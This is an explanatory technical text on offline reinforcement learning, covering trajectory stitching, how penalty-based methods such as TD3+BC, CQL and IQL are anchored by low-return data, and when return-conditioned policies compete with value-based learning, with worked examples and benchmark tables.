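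One difficulty is deciding which states to connect. Two points on opposite sides of a wall are close together in space but may be many steps apart. *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a network to estimate the number of steps between states. The method takes a segment of one trajectory and picks a recorded state a set number of steps away. A generative model proposes actions to connect the two, and a learned simulator predicts where those actions would lead. The generative model then uses the difference between the predicted and intended states to correct its proposal. An ordinary offline algorithm trains on both the original data and the new trajectories.

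Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated navigation and manipulation. In the five navigation tasks, the recorded trajectories are short fragments, so reaching a distant goal requires stitching several together. They trained two value-based algorithms, IQL and the newer FQL, with eight random seeds per task. The scores are success rates in per cent.

| Task | IQL, original data | IQL with ASTRO | FQL, original data | FQL with ASTRO |
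|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 26.2 | 51.7 | 29.2 | 57.3 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29.7 | 31.4 | 17.5 | 30.0 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2.4 | 12.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Ant moving a ball | 3.7 | 14.6 | 22.4 | 49.3 |
| Average of three manipulation tasks | 38.5 | 44.1 | 72.9 | 78.4 |

Averaged over all eight tasks and both algorithms, success rose from 29.6% to 39.3%, a relative gain of 32.7%. Much of the benefit came from how the method chose which states to connect. On four of the navigation tasks, FQL averaged 18.6 with the original data, 24.6 when the method connected randomly chosen states, and 36.8 with the full method. Stitching did not solve the giant maze, where IQL never reached the goal with or without the extra trajectories.

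Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, made much more progress in that maze by planning a route through the recorded states. Their method also estimates the number of steps between states. It groups nearby states from different trajectories into the nodes of a graph, and joins two nodes with an edge if the estimated distance between them is short. To reach a goal, a shortest-path algorithm chooses the next node and a learned policy moves the ant towards it.

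For the giant maze with short fragments, Baek and colleagues built a graph of 1,966 nodes from the 8% of the dataset's million states where the recorded movement was most efficient. Their method scored 88.3, compared with 75.3 when they built the graph from all the states. The best of seven earlier methods scored 1.0 with the short fragments and 67.3 in the same maze when it learned from longer trajectories, which suggests that connecting the fragments was the main obstacle. These scores are not directly comparable with ASTRO's, because Baek and colleagues average over five goals and give the policy the goal as an input.

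Work on explicit stitching continues in robotics, where *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) proposes rewriting recorded robot data with verified local stitches.

### Learned scores compared with the recorded trajectories

Hopper medium-replay is a useful test of whether the best trajectory is a ceiling, because both its returns and many learned scores are available.

| Trajectory or learned policy | Score on hopper medium-replay |
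|---|---|
| Average trajectory, 2023 count | 15 |
| BC, as reported in 2022 | 29.6 |
| BC after stitching, 2022 | 50.2 |
| CQL, as reported in 2022 | 95.0 |
| Best trajectory, 2023 count | Just under 99 |
| Method of Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026 | 110.7 |

BC scored above the average trajectory, probably in part because the better hopper runs are longer and supply more of its training examples. CQL came close to the best trajectory in the data. The 2026 method surpassed that trajectory, and the comparison understates its lead because the method's score is an average over test runs, whereas the best trajectory is a single run.

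A method can score above the maximum without stitching trajectories together. The SAC agent that collected the data adds randomness to its actions as it explores, so a learned policy can improve on the agent's runs by acting less randomly. Either way, a target of 99 would have been too low for this dataset.

The fragmented giant maze tests stitching more directly. A typical recorded trajectory covers only a short stretch, and a goal-conditioned version of BC scored 0.0 in the tests by Baek and colleagues. Their own method scored 88.3 in 2025, far above what copying individual trajectories could achieve.

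In D4RL's ant mazes, a successful run has a return of 1 and a failed run has a return of 0, so no policy can beat the best trajectory and the useful target is a success rate. *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 92.2 on the medium-play dataset and 44.2 on large-play, compared with 71.2 and 39.6 for IQL. Its method estimates how likely each recorded action is to lead to the goal. In one medium-maze dataset, these estimates distinguished better from worse behaviour for 92% of the state-action pairs, compared with 25% for trajectory returns. Some of the segments with high estimates came from failed runs, which a filter on returns would have discarded.

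## Why a low-return majority holds a learned policy back

The guarantee Rashidinejad and colleagues proved depends on how many good transitions a dataset contains, so adding poor ones should do no harm. Practical algorithms often fall well short of this guarantee. Hong, Kumar and colleagues found in 2023 that leading offline algorithms barely improved on a dataset's average return when most of its trajectories were poor.

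The penalty in the guarantee shrinks as the number of examples of an action grows, whereas most practical penalties depend on the proportion of the time each action was chosen in a given state. If a dataset holds 1,000 examples of a good action and 9,000 of a worse one for one state, the good action is well tested, but a policy that always chooses it still differs greatly from the data.

### Estimated return minus a penalty

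Hong, Kumar and colleagues write the objective that most offline algorithms share as

maximise J(π) − β · E[C(s, a)]

Here J(π) is the estimated return of the policy π, and C(s, a) measures how far the policy departs from the recorded action a in state s. E is the average over the dataset, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average weights every transition equally, so the most common actions largely determine where the penalty is smallest. If those actions come from poor trajectories, the penalty pulls the policy towards them, which causes anchoring. Three widely used algorithms apply the penalty in different places.

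TD3+BC applies it to the policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a copying term to the online algorithm TD3, so that the policy maximises the average over the dataset of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The second part is the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Because λ multiplies the value estimate, a larger λ makes the policy copy the recorded actions less closely.

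Conservative Q-learning (CQL) applies the penalty to the value estimates by adding a term to their training loss. This term lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the ordinary loss still ties the values of recorded actions to their observed rewards, so with a suitable β the extra term mainly lowers the values of unrecorded actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, the resulting estimates are lower bounds on the policy's true values.

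In conservative Q-learning (CQL), how often an action appears in the data still affects its learned value. According to *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), one update lowers an action's value by β(π(a | s)/μ(a | s) − 1), where μ(a | s) is the action's share of the data in that state. If the policy takes an action ten times as often as the behaviour policy did, the action's value falls by 9β. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(Q), the CQL penalty is equivalent to a copying term that raises the probability of every recorded action, good or bad.

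Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values only from recorded actions, then trains the policy to copy those actions with weights of exp(A/τ), without a separate penalty. The advantage A is how much an action's estimated value exceeds that of its state, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour better actions. An ideal policy trained this way takes each action with probability proportional to μ(a | s) · exp(A/τ), so an action's share of the data still affects how often the policy takes it.

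### A worked example in one state

Suppose that in one state 90% of the recorded actions are −1, with a reward of 0, and 10% are +1, with a reward of 1. The run then ends. The value estimate is (a + 1)/2, which is correct for both recorded actions. TD3+BC chooses the action a that maximises

λ(a + 1)/2 − [0.9(a + 1)² + 0.1(a − 1)²]

The derivative is λ/2 − 2(a + 0.8), and setting it to zero gives

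a = −0.8 + λ/4

The starting point, −0.8, is the mean recorded action, and reaching +1 requires λ = 7.2. If a share p of the recorded actions is good, the required λ is 8(1 − p), which is 4 when half the actions are good and 0.8 when 90% are.

CQL and IQL show the same dependence if the policy can only choose between −1 and +1. If the policy always takes the good action, that action has the higher value after one CQL update only if β is less than p. With a temperature of 0.5, IQL weights the good action e² (about 7.4) times as heavily as the poor one.

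| Share of good actions | λ that TD3+BC needs to reach +1 | β below which CQL still prefers +1 | How often ideal IQL takes +1 (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 99% |

The value estimates are correct in every row, so the low-return majority does its damage through the penalty alone.

In TD3+BC, Fujimoto and Gu set λ by dividing a constant α, 2.5 by default, by the average absolute value estimate. In the example that average is 0.1, so λ would be 25, more than enough for the policy to choose the good action. But this depends on the poor action being worth exactly 0. In a long task, both actions would also lead to later rewards. If these add 10 to both values, the good action is still better by 1, but the average value rises to 10.1, λ falls to about 0.25, and the policy chooses −0.74. Anchoring is therefore a greater danger when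 one action affects only a small part of the return, as in a run of 1,000 steps.

A finite λ can reach the best action in this example because the estimated value keeps rising up to the edge of the recorded range. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a harder case, where the value peaks at some action. At the peak the value has no slope, but the copying term still pulls towards the data, so the policy always settles short of the best action. In the paper's test, the best action was (0, 0) and the data were centred on (2, 2). Policies trained with squared distance, a penalty on differences between probability distributions, or weighted copying all settled on compromises, and weighted copying ended closest to the best action. If the value is −(x² + y²), the squared-distance penalty puts each coordinate at 2/(1 + λ),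 which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it.

The same paper tests a remedy on the benchmark robots. Halfway through training, its method starts replacing some of the recorded actions that the policy is trained to imitate with actions from a slowly updated copy of the policy. It does this where the policy's own action is closer than the recorded one to the direction in which the estimated value rises. With this change, TD3+BC's score on hopper medium-replay rose from 60.9 to 101.4. Across all the algorithms tested, the average gain was 7.5 points on medium-replay data, 6.8 on medium and 4.4 on medium-expert, the same order in which the paper ranks these datasets by their share of poor actions.

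An older test supports the same conclusion. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert data for walker2d and halfcheetah, and CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. If the total amount of data stayed the same, however, the expert examples also became scarcer, so the drop can't be attributed to anchoring alone. The 2026 comparison avoids this problem because it changes the copying targets but not the dataset.

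### Settling on an action nobody took

For any λ between 0 and 7.2, the policy in the example chooses an action between −0.8 and +1 that nobody took in the dataset. At λ = 3.2 it chooses 0. If −1 and +1 mean steering left and right around an obstacle, 0 means driving into it. The estimated value of 0 is 0.5, halfway between the recorded rewards, only because the dataset has no reward for that action to correct the estimate. Loosening the penalty moderately can therefore be worse than not loosening it at all.

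This problem is separate from the low-return majority. With balanced data and two equally good actions, a policy that copies by squared distance would still choose 0. IQL's weighting doesn't solve the problem if the policy is a single bell curve (a Gaussian), as in many continuous-control algorithms. With 10% good actions and a temperature of 0.5, the weighted mean is −0.10. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the same obstacle as the reason researchers now train policies that can represent several peaks, or modes.

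Most of these expressive policies use diffusion or flow matching. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains, while a flow policy turns the noise into an action along a learned path. Either can steer left on some attempts and right on others without choosing the middle. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Diffusion Q-Learning, an influential 2022 method, as TD3+BC with a diffusion policy in place of the Gaussian.

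An expressive policy that copies the example data perfectly still takes the poor action 90% of the time and earns 0.1 on average, the same as the average return in the data. Results from replacing the copying targets show that anchoring persists in such policies. With the replacement, EDP, a diffusion method from 2023, improved from 83.0 to 101.9 on hopper medium-replay, and its average over nine locomotion datasets rose from 82.4 to 88.0.

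Choosing the better mode is also technically difficult. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a flow model that takes several steps to produce an action is hard to turn into a stable, high-value policy. *Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (2026) instead trains a policy that produces an action in one step, and matches its actions with high-value proposals from a reference policy that stays near the data. This avoids following the slope of the value estimates into regions without data, but the method still relies on those estimates to rank the proposals.

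In *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it constraint conflict when several behaviour policies recorded incompatible actions and the penalty pulls the learned policy towards an ineffective average. Their method, Adaptive Weighted Constraint, changes the penalty's target. It gives recorded actions more weight the closer they are to the policy's current action, and drops those with very little weight. The target is then the weighted geometric median of the remaining actions, which is the point with the smallest total weighted distance to them. Outliers affect this median less than they would affect a mean.

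In the single-state example, the median is always one of the two recorded actions, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy towards the gap between them. Without the distance weights, the median would be −1, the majority's action. With them (ignoring the filter and a small constant), it becomes +1 only once the policy's own action is above 0.5. A policy that starts near −1 needs a λ above 6 to get that far, which is not much lower than the original 7.2. The method protects a policy that is already near a good mode, but still relies on the value estimates to move it there.

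Chen and colleagues report that their method scored 102.1 on the benchmark's hopper medium-replay dataset and 96.8 on walker2d medium-replay, while TD3+BC scored 60.9 and 81.8. Their method had the best score of the six compared on five of nine datasets.

### One penalty strength for every dataset

In *Expert or Not?*, Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025) trained TD3+BC on datasets of different quality, using 12 values of α and three random seeds. Raising α, which weakens copying, improved scores on the lower-quality datasets, while scores on the high-quality ones stayed the same or fell. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the share of good trajectories, but anchoring would produce this pattern.

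The single-state example suggests why weak copying hurts on good data. Suppose the allowed actions extend to +3, the dataset contains none above +1, and the value estimate continues along the same line. With 10% good actions, λ = 7.2 moves the policy exactly to +1. With 90% good actions, the same λ moves it to 2.6. The estimated value there is 1.8, which is higher than any recorded reward, and the true value is unknown. Leaving λ near 0.8 would have kept the policy close to +1.

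Removing the copying term altogether is worse. In their 2021 tests, Fujimoto and Gu found that TD3 performed badly without it except on some of the random datasets. Scores barely differed between α = 2 and α = 3, but on some tasks they began to fall at 1 and at 4. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, TD3+BC also trains two value networks and uses the smaller of their estimates, which reduces overestimation but doesn't replace the copying term.

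Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that strong methods tuned separately for each dataset do much worse when they must use one setting for all of them. Their algorithm learns α. After a trial update of the policy, it adjusts α according to how the update changed the estimated value and the distance from recorded actions, and it penalises abrupt changes in either. With one configuration for all 39 datasets, this improved normalised performance by an average of 35% over the baseline.

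### When behaviour varies more in some states than in others

A well-chosen strength can still fail within one dataset if the recorded behaviour varies more in some states than in others. Singh and colleagues call such data heteroskedastic. In their example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they differ widely when merging onto a motorway, where some merge quickly and safely and others hesitate or take risks. A learned policy should follow the data closely at the light and select among the recorded behaviours when merging, but a single β or λ applies the same strength in both places.

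The numbers from the single-state example illustrate the conflict. Suppose the merging state needs λ = 7.2 and every recorded action at the light is 0. If the value estimate at the light has a spurious slope of one half, as in the example, the same λ moves the policy's action there 1.8 away from the recorded one.

In 2022 Singh and colleagues tested two offline methods, CQL and a weighted-copying method, in a maze of wide rooms and narrow hallways. The recorded actions led towards the goal in the hallways but went in all directions in the rooms, because wandering there rarely meant hitting a wall. Even when tuned to their best results, both methods got stuck in the rooms. With weaker penalties for departing from the data, their policies hit the hallway walls. Singh and colleagues also proved that when a policy's departure from the data varies greatly between states, such a penalty may allow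 only limited improvement over the behaviour policy, even at the best possible strength.

Their remedy relies on the difference between matching a distribution and staying within its support. A distribution constraint compares how often each action occurs under the policy and in the data, so it penalizes a policy that always chooses the 10% action. A support constraint excludes only actions that the behaviour policy never takes. In the single-state example, it allows +1 without penalty, whatever its share of the data, and still rules out 0. At the red light, where the data contain only one action, the policy must take that action.

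The method, called *ReDS* in its published version, approximates a support constraint by changing CQL. Ordinary CQL raises the values of all recorded actions, including common but poor ones. ReDS trains an additional policy to find these poor actions by copying recorded actions, giving more weight to those with lower advantage. It then lowers the values of actions drawn half from this policy and half from the learned policy, which offsets the boost that poor recorded actions would otherwise get. In the maze, ReDS succeeded 80% of the time.

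Singh and colleagues then built new ant-maze datasets. In the "noisy" ones, the randomness of the recorded actions changes from place to place, and in the "biased" ones, the habits of the behaviour policy do. They measured how much a CQL policy's divergence from the data varied between states. The standard deviation was 18 for the noisy data and 9 for the biased data, compared with 2 for the standard D4RL versions. These were the scores in 2022:

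| Dataset | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 41 | 45 |

ReDS was clearly better on the noisy data and no better overall on the biased data. The averages cover only three seeds, and the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by running checkpoints in the simulator. Two earlier methods that also aim to stay within the data's support, BEAR and EDAC, scored 0 on all four datasets, so how an algorithm enforces this constraint matters at least as much as the constraint itself.

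A support constraint has its own weakness, because it allows an action that was tried only once, with a lucky result, even though that action's value estimate is unreliable. Penalties based on frequency give some protection against such actions, but they also hold back rare actions that are good.

### Adjusting the constraint during training

In 2025, Luo and colleagues trained a network to set the strength of the penalty for each state, raising it where the policy gives recorded actions too little probability and lowering it where the policy is already close to them. The policy is allowed to move further from the recorded actions as training proceeds. This did not work well on its own with poor data, because the penalty still encouraged the policy to copy bad actions, so they applied it only to better parts of the dataset.

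Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, adjust the type of constraint as well as its strength. Their ideal policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/τ) · μ(a | s)^k

With k = 0, the formula gives a support constraint, where an action's frequency has no effect as long as it is above zero. With k = 1, it gives the policy that IQL-style weighted copying would ideally produce. As k grows further, the policy increasingly copies the most common action. In the example with 10% good actions and a temperature of 0.5, the policy takes the good action 88% of the time with k = 0, 45% with k = 1 and 8% with k = 2, which is below the behaviour policy's 10%.

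The algorithm sets k automatically. It estimates the behaviour policy from the data and requires the learned policy's actions to be, on average, sufficiently likely under that estimate. It raises k when they are not likely enough and lowers it when they are more likely than required. In the experiments, k typically rose early in training, when value estimates were still poor, and fell later. Han and colleagues compared this adaptive version with versions that fixed k at 0, at 1 and at a very high value. The adaptive version did best across the six datasets in that comparison, scoring 100.6 on hopper medium-replay.

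This approach does not fully solve the problem that Singh and colleagues identified, because it uses one value of k for all states and enforces the likelihood requirement only on average. It also depends on a good estimate of the behaviour policy. When Han and colleagues replaced their Gaussian estimate with a more flexible generative model, performance dropped on two walker2d datasets because the flexible model gave too much probability to actions that were not in the data, which weakened the constraint.

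Any method that loosens the penalty risks bringing back the overestimated values the penalty was meant to prevent. *Proximal Action Replacement* measured this risk in 2026 by removing a safeguard that gives less weight to replacement actions whose estimated values are unusual for their state. Without the safeguard, TD3+BC still improved from 60.9 to 95.2 on hopper medium-replay. But performance on the medium-expert datasets fell so sharply that the average over all nine datasets was 74.3, compared with 75.3 for unmodified TD3+BC and 87.7 with the safeguard.

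## Choosing a learning method for the data at hand

BC, filtered BC and return-conditioned policies do not estimate values, so they avoid the problem of overestimating them. On some datasets these simpler methods perform as well as value-based methods or better. A dataset's return distribution gives a first indication of which method to try.

### What each method does with returns

Behavior cloning (BC) ignores returns, so at best it achieves about the dataset's average return, or somewhat more if the better trajectories are longer. It suits a dataset whose return histogram has one narrow peak at a return that is already good enough.

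Filtered BC uses returns only to rank trajectories, then copies those above a cut-off. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that this method earns at least the cut-off return in a deterministic task. The proof assumes unlimited data, good runs from every starting state and a policy that also sees the reward earned so far. Filtered BC suits datasets whose returns form two well-separated peaks, with plenty of runs in the upper one. In the half-expert hopper data, only about 2% of episodes are expert, so the guaranteed return is low unless the filter keeps only about that share.

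A return-conditioned policy trains on every trajectory, with each action labelled by the return that followed it. At test time, the user requests a high return, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as the run proceeds. In principle, the policy can match the best trajectories. The method suits datasets with a broad spread of returns and many trajectories near the requested return. One example, the Decision Transformer (DT), uses the last 20 or so steps to choose each action. RvS, a simpler design, uses only the current state and the average reward per step it should earn from then on.

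Value-based methods such as CQL and IQL never use a trajectory's total return. They can stitch together good parts of different trajectories, so they suit data in which good actions are scattered across many mediocre runs. A low-return majority can still hurt their performance, because these methods keep the learned policy close to the behavior in the data.

### When value-based learning beats copying

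Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare guarantees for BC and a pessimistic value-based learner. They assume sparse rewards that total at most 1 per run, as when a robot either succeeds or fails. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, BC's expected shortfall from the optimal policy is at most about

(C − 1)·H/2 + S·H/N

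and the value-based learner's is at most about

√(C·S·H/N) + C·S·H/N

As before, C is the coverage coefficient, S is the number of states, and N is the number of transitions. H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

BC's first term does not contain N, so collecting more data of the same quality leaves it unchanged. With H = 100, a C of only 1.01 allows a shortfall of 0.5, half the largest possible return. Both value-based terms shrink as N grows. These are upper limits on the shortfall, so they don't predict scores.

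If all the data come from the optimal policy, C is 1 and BC's first term disappears. The remaining term, S·H/N, is the best guarantee any method can achieve, up to logarithmic factors. The errors then come from states missing from the data, where a value-based learner has no more information than BC, so it needs some other advantage to outperform BC.

Noisy data can help because an expert who sometimes strays and recovers provides examples of the consequences of mistakes and how to correct them, which clean demonstrations lack. Kumar and colleagues prove that if such data sufficiently cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits often, the shortfall of value-based learning can grow with √H, where H is the number of steps in the task, while that of BC trained on the same amount of expert data grows with H. Lengthening a task from 100 to 10,000 steps multiplies √H by 10 and H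 by 100, so long tasks favour value-based learning.

Sparse rewards tighten both guarantees, because a mistake can lower the return by at most 1. BC's bound scales with H instead of H². The value-based bound improves more, with H under the square root instead of the H⁵ in the earlier result of Rashidinejad and colleagues.

A task may have only a few states that require an exact action. Kumar and colleagues call a state critical if few of its actions are nearly as good as the best one. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it must line up carefully with a narrow doorway. A value-based learner can use rewards to find any good enough route across the room, while BC tries to match the expert everywhere. Under simplified assumptions, including that the dataset has examples of every action in every state, one value-based method does at least as well as BC if a run contains about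 one critical state on average. This advantage disappears along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal.

Filtering out poor runs lowers C but only partly closes the gap. Keeping only 10% of the transitions makes BC's second term ten times larger, and the shortfall still grows with H.

In their 2022 experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained BC and CQL on three simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards. The noisy data included failed attempts by a scripted expert, and each dataset for a task was the same size. These were the success rates in per cent:

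| Task | BC, expert data | CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Noisy data helped CQL far more than tuning did. Without tuning, CQL did worse than BC on two of the three tasks. The researchers tuned it without running policies in the simulator. For example, when its value estimates became extremely negative, they randomly switched off parts of the value network during training to prevent overfitting.

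Varying the starting positions also favoured CQL in 2022, when tuned CQL succeeded 67.0% of the time on expert data from a medium ant maze and BC succeeded 55.2% of the time. BC kept its lead on human demonstrations of opening a door, with 86.3% against CQL's 79.1%. The 2026 door results of Younis and colleagues also suggest that untuned value-based learning is a poor default for clean demonstrations.

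### What a return-conditioned policy needs

With unlimited data and a perfect model, a return-conditioned policy takes action a in state s with probability

μ(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here μ(a | s) is the action's share of the data in that state and g is the requested return. The fraction compares how often g followed this action with how often it followed any action.

In the earlier single-state example with 10% good actions, only the good action earns a return of 1. Requesting that return therefore gives the good action a probability of 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1, so the low-return majority doesn't influence the policy.

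This depends on the outcomes being certain. Suppose the good action earns 1 nine times out of ten and the poor action does so one time in ten. Good actions that succeeded then make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the data, and so do poor actions that succeeded (0.9 × 0.1 = 9%). A policy conditioned on a return of 1 picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while always choosing the good action would earn 0.9. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this example to show that no choice of target return can fix the problem, since the only other recorded return is 0.

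Their main theorem states the conditions precisely. For a task of T steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's average return falls below the requested return by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · T²

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome, and α is the smallest share of runs, over all starting states, that achieved the requested return. In a ten-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the limit is 1.2. With α = 0.01 it is 10.2, more than the largest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. When ε is zero the limit is zero, but a separate bound for limited data still grows with 1/α.

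High returns can be extremely rare even when every useful action is common. In another of their examples, the first action leads to one of two places. In the better place, the right action earns 1 per step, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the worse place, an action earns 0.5 per step, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. Most runs with a moderate return therefore went to the worse place. Only a return above T/2, where T is the number of steps, must have come from the better place. For T = 20, at most one run in ten billion has a return that high, but a value-based learner doesn't need such runs.

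In a 2022 experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues isolated the effect of returns by scoring the same random movements of a point in a plane with three reward rules. When the reward rose smoothly towards a goal, return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as IQL. When only reaching the goal gave a reward, the policies struggled. The third rule surrounded the goal with a ring of negative rewards, which made positive returns very rare in the data, and the policies never learned to achieve one.

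Return-conditioned learning also isn't guaranteed to stitch. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Free from Bellman Completeness* with two tasks that have different rewards but identical records of states, actions and subsequent returns. A policy that sees only the current state and the requested return can't distinguish the tasks, and in one of them it falls at least 0.5 short of the best return. This happens even though the task is deterministic and the data contain every action in every state.

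The same paper describes a case that favours return conditioning. If the data include optimal runs, a small network can be enough to represent the best return-conditioned policy, while a value network may have to grow in proportion to the number of states to keep its backups accurate. If the data include none, Zhou and colleagues suggest learning a simulator and a copy of the behaviour policy, then generating new trajectories that may combine parts of the old ones.

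Apparent stitching can simply be copying. In a 2022 test by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the usual first actions led to states from which other runs reached the goal, and RvS nearly matched the value-based methods. DT failed because it also uses the history of the run, and no recorded run with that history reached the goal. When the researchers added runs that started in the wrong direction, RvS did no better than filtered BC, and TD3+BC also struggled.

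In 2022 tests on D4RL data, value-based methods performed best on most of the datasets, especially the ant mazes. Decision Transformer (DT) did best on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of pen twirling, where returns were high but the data covered few states. With 5,000 expert trajectories for the same task, the value-based methods did about as well as DT.

### Requesting more than the data contain

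Someone who wants a better policy than any in the dataset may request a return that no trajectory achieved, but training does not determine how the network will respond. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested policies trained on walker2d data by requesting higher and higher returns. On medium-replay data, RvS's performance improved until the request neared the best recorded return, then collapsed. It stayed stable on the medium and medium-expert data, which contain a larger share of high returns. DT stayed stable on all three datasets.

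Nguyen and colleagues suspected that DT was ignoring requests for impossibly high returns. A transformer receives the state and the requested return as separate inputs and can learn to give either one little weight. When the researchers combined the two into a single input, DT's performance also fell sharply for requested returns above those in the data. DT's stability therefore doesn't mean that it can achieve the higher returns.

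Their remedy, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC), changes both the sampling and the training objective. It groups trajectories into 20 bins by return and draws from a bin with probability proportional to

f/(f + 0.01) · exp(−d/κ)

Here f is the bin's share of the trajectories, d is the distance from the bin's average return to the maximum return, and κ is the distance from the 90th-percentile return to the maximum. If a low-return bin with d = 3κ holds half the trajectories and a bin at the maximum holds 0.1% of them, ordinary sampling would draw from the low-return bin 500 times as often as from the top bin. CWBC instead draws from the top bin nearly twice as often as from the low-return bin.

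CWBC also trains the policy to handle requests for impossibly high returns. It raises the return labels of the top 5% of trajectories by a random amount, to at least the dataset's maximum, and still trains the policy to predict the recorded actions. The policy learns to respond to an excessive request as it would to a very high but realistic one.

In 2022, combining altered labels with reweighting raised RvS's average score over nine locomotion datasets from 64.6 to 76.5. Altered labels alone raised it to 73.1, while reweighting alone lowered it to 61.7. Ordinary RvS scored lower here than in its original paper because the researchers requested the expert's return on every dataset, whereas the original paper tuned the requested return in the simulator.

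The 2022 results differ by dataset type. Each score averages hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d, and filtered BC copied the top 10% of trajectories.

| Dataset type | Filtered BC | RvS | RvS with CWBC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 58.1 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| medium-replay | 59.7 | 47.1 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| medium-expert | 104.3 | 98.1 | 102.9 | 99.1 |

On medium-replay, CWBC outperformed filtered BC on hopper and walker2d but not on halfcheetah. Nguyen and colleagues think the top tenth of a replay buffer still varies too much in quality for simple copying. In medium-expert data the top tenth is much more uniform, and filtered BC had the best average in the table. Lin, Wang and Zheng's 2026 results show that value-based methods have since exceeded that average.

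A policy trained with CWBC can sometimes earn more than the best return in its dataset. In 2022 experiments on the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, it did so by a wide margin when conditioned on five times that return. It was still far from solving Qbert, where it scored 19.1 and CQL scored 104.2.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained DT, CQL and IQL on four D4RL datasets for the four-legged ant robot, with four random seeds. One version kept the usual reward at every step. In the sparse version, a run earned 1 if its original return was in the top quarter of the dataset and 0 otherwise. These are the scores on the two mixed-quality datasets:

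| Dataset | Reward | DT | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-replay | Every step | 88.1 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| medium-replay | Sparse | 66.3 | 72.0 | 42.1 |
| medium-expert | Every step | 90.2 | 107.0 | 124.2 |
| medium-expert | Sparse | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 |

IQL scored highest when every step carried a reward, but its score on medium-replay data fell by more than half when rewards were sparse. DT did much better on medium-expert data with sparse rewards than with the original ones. Caunhye and Jeewa suggest that this is because a transformer is good at connecting a late reward with earlier actions. The labels may also explain the improvement, because requesting a return of 1 makes DT imitate the top quarter of runs. In medium-expert data these are probably mostly expert runs, so DT would behave much like filtered BC.

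The comparison covers only one robot, and some CQL and IQL scores had standard deviations of about 21 points. DT's scores varied less between seeds, but it took 7.5 hours to train, compared with 5 for CQL and 2 for IQL.

*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (Tarasov, Nikulin et al., 2025) compares copying with value learning on more than 150 datasets. In in-context reinforcement learning, a transformer trains on histories from many tasks, then adapts to a new task from its own recent attempts, without changing its weights. The standard method, Algorithm Distillation, trains the transformer to predict the next action in other agents' learning histories. Tarasov and colleagues kept the transformer but trained it with value-based objectives. On new goals in grid tasks, average performance improved by 28.8% with CQL, 23.7% with IQL and 16.6% with DQN, a Q-learning method with no offline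 constraint.

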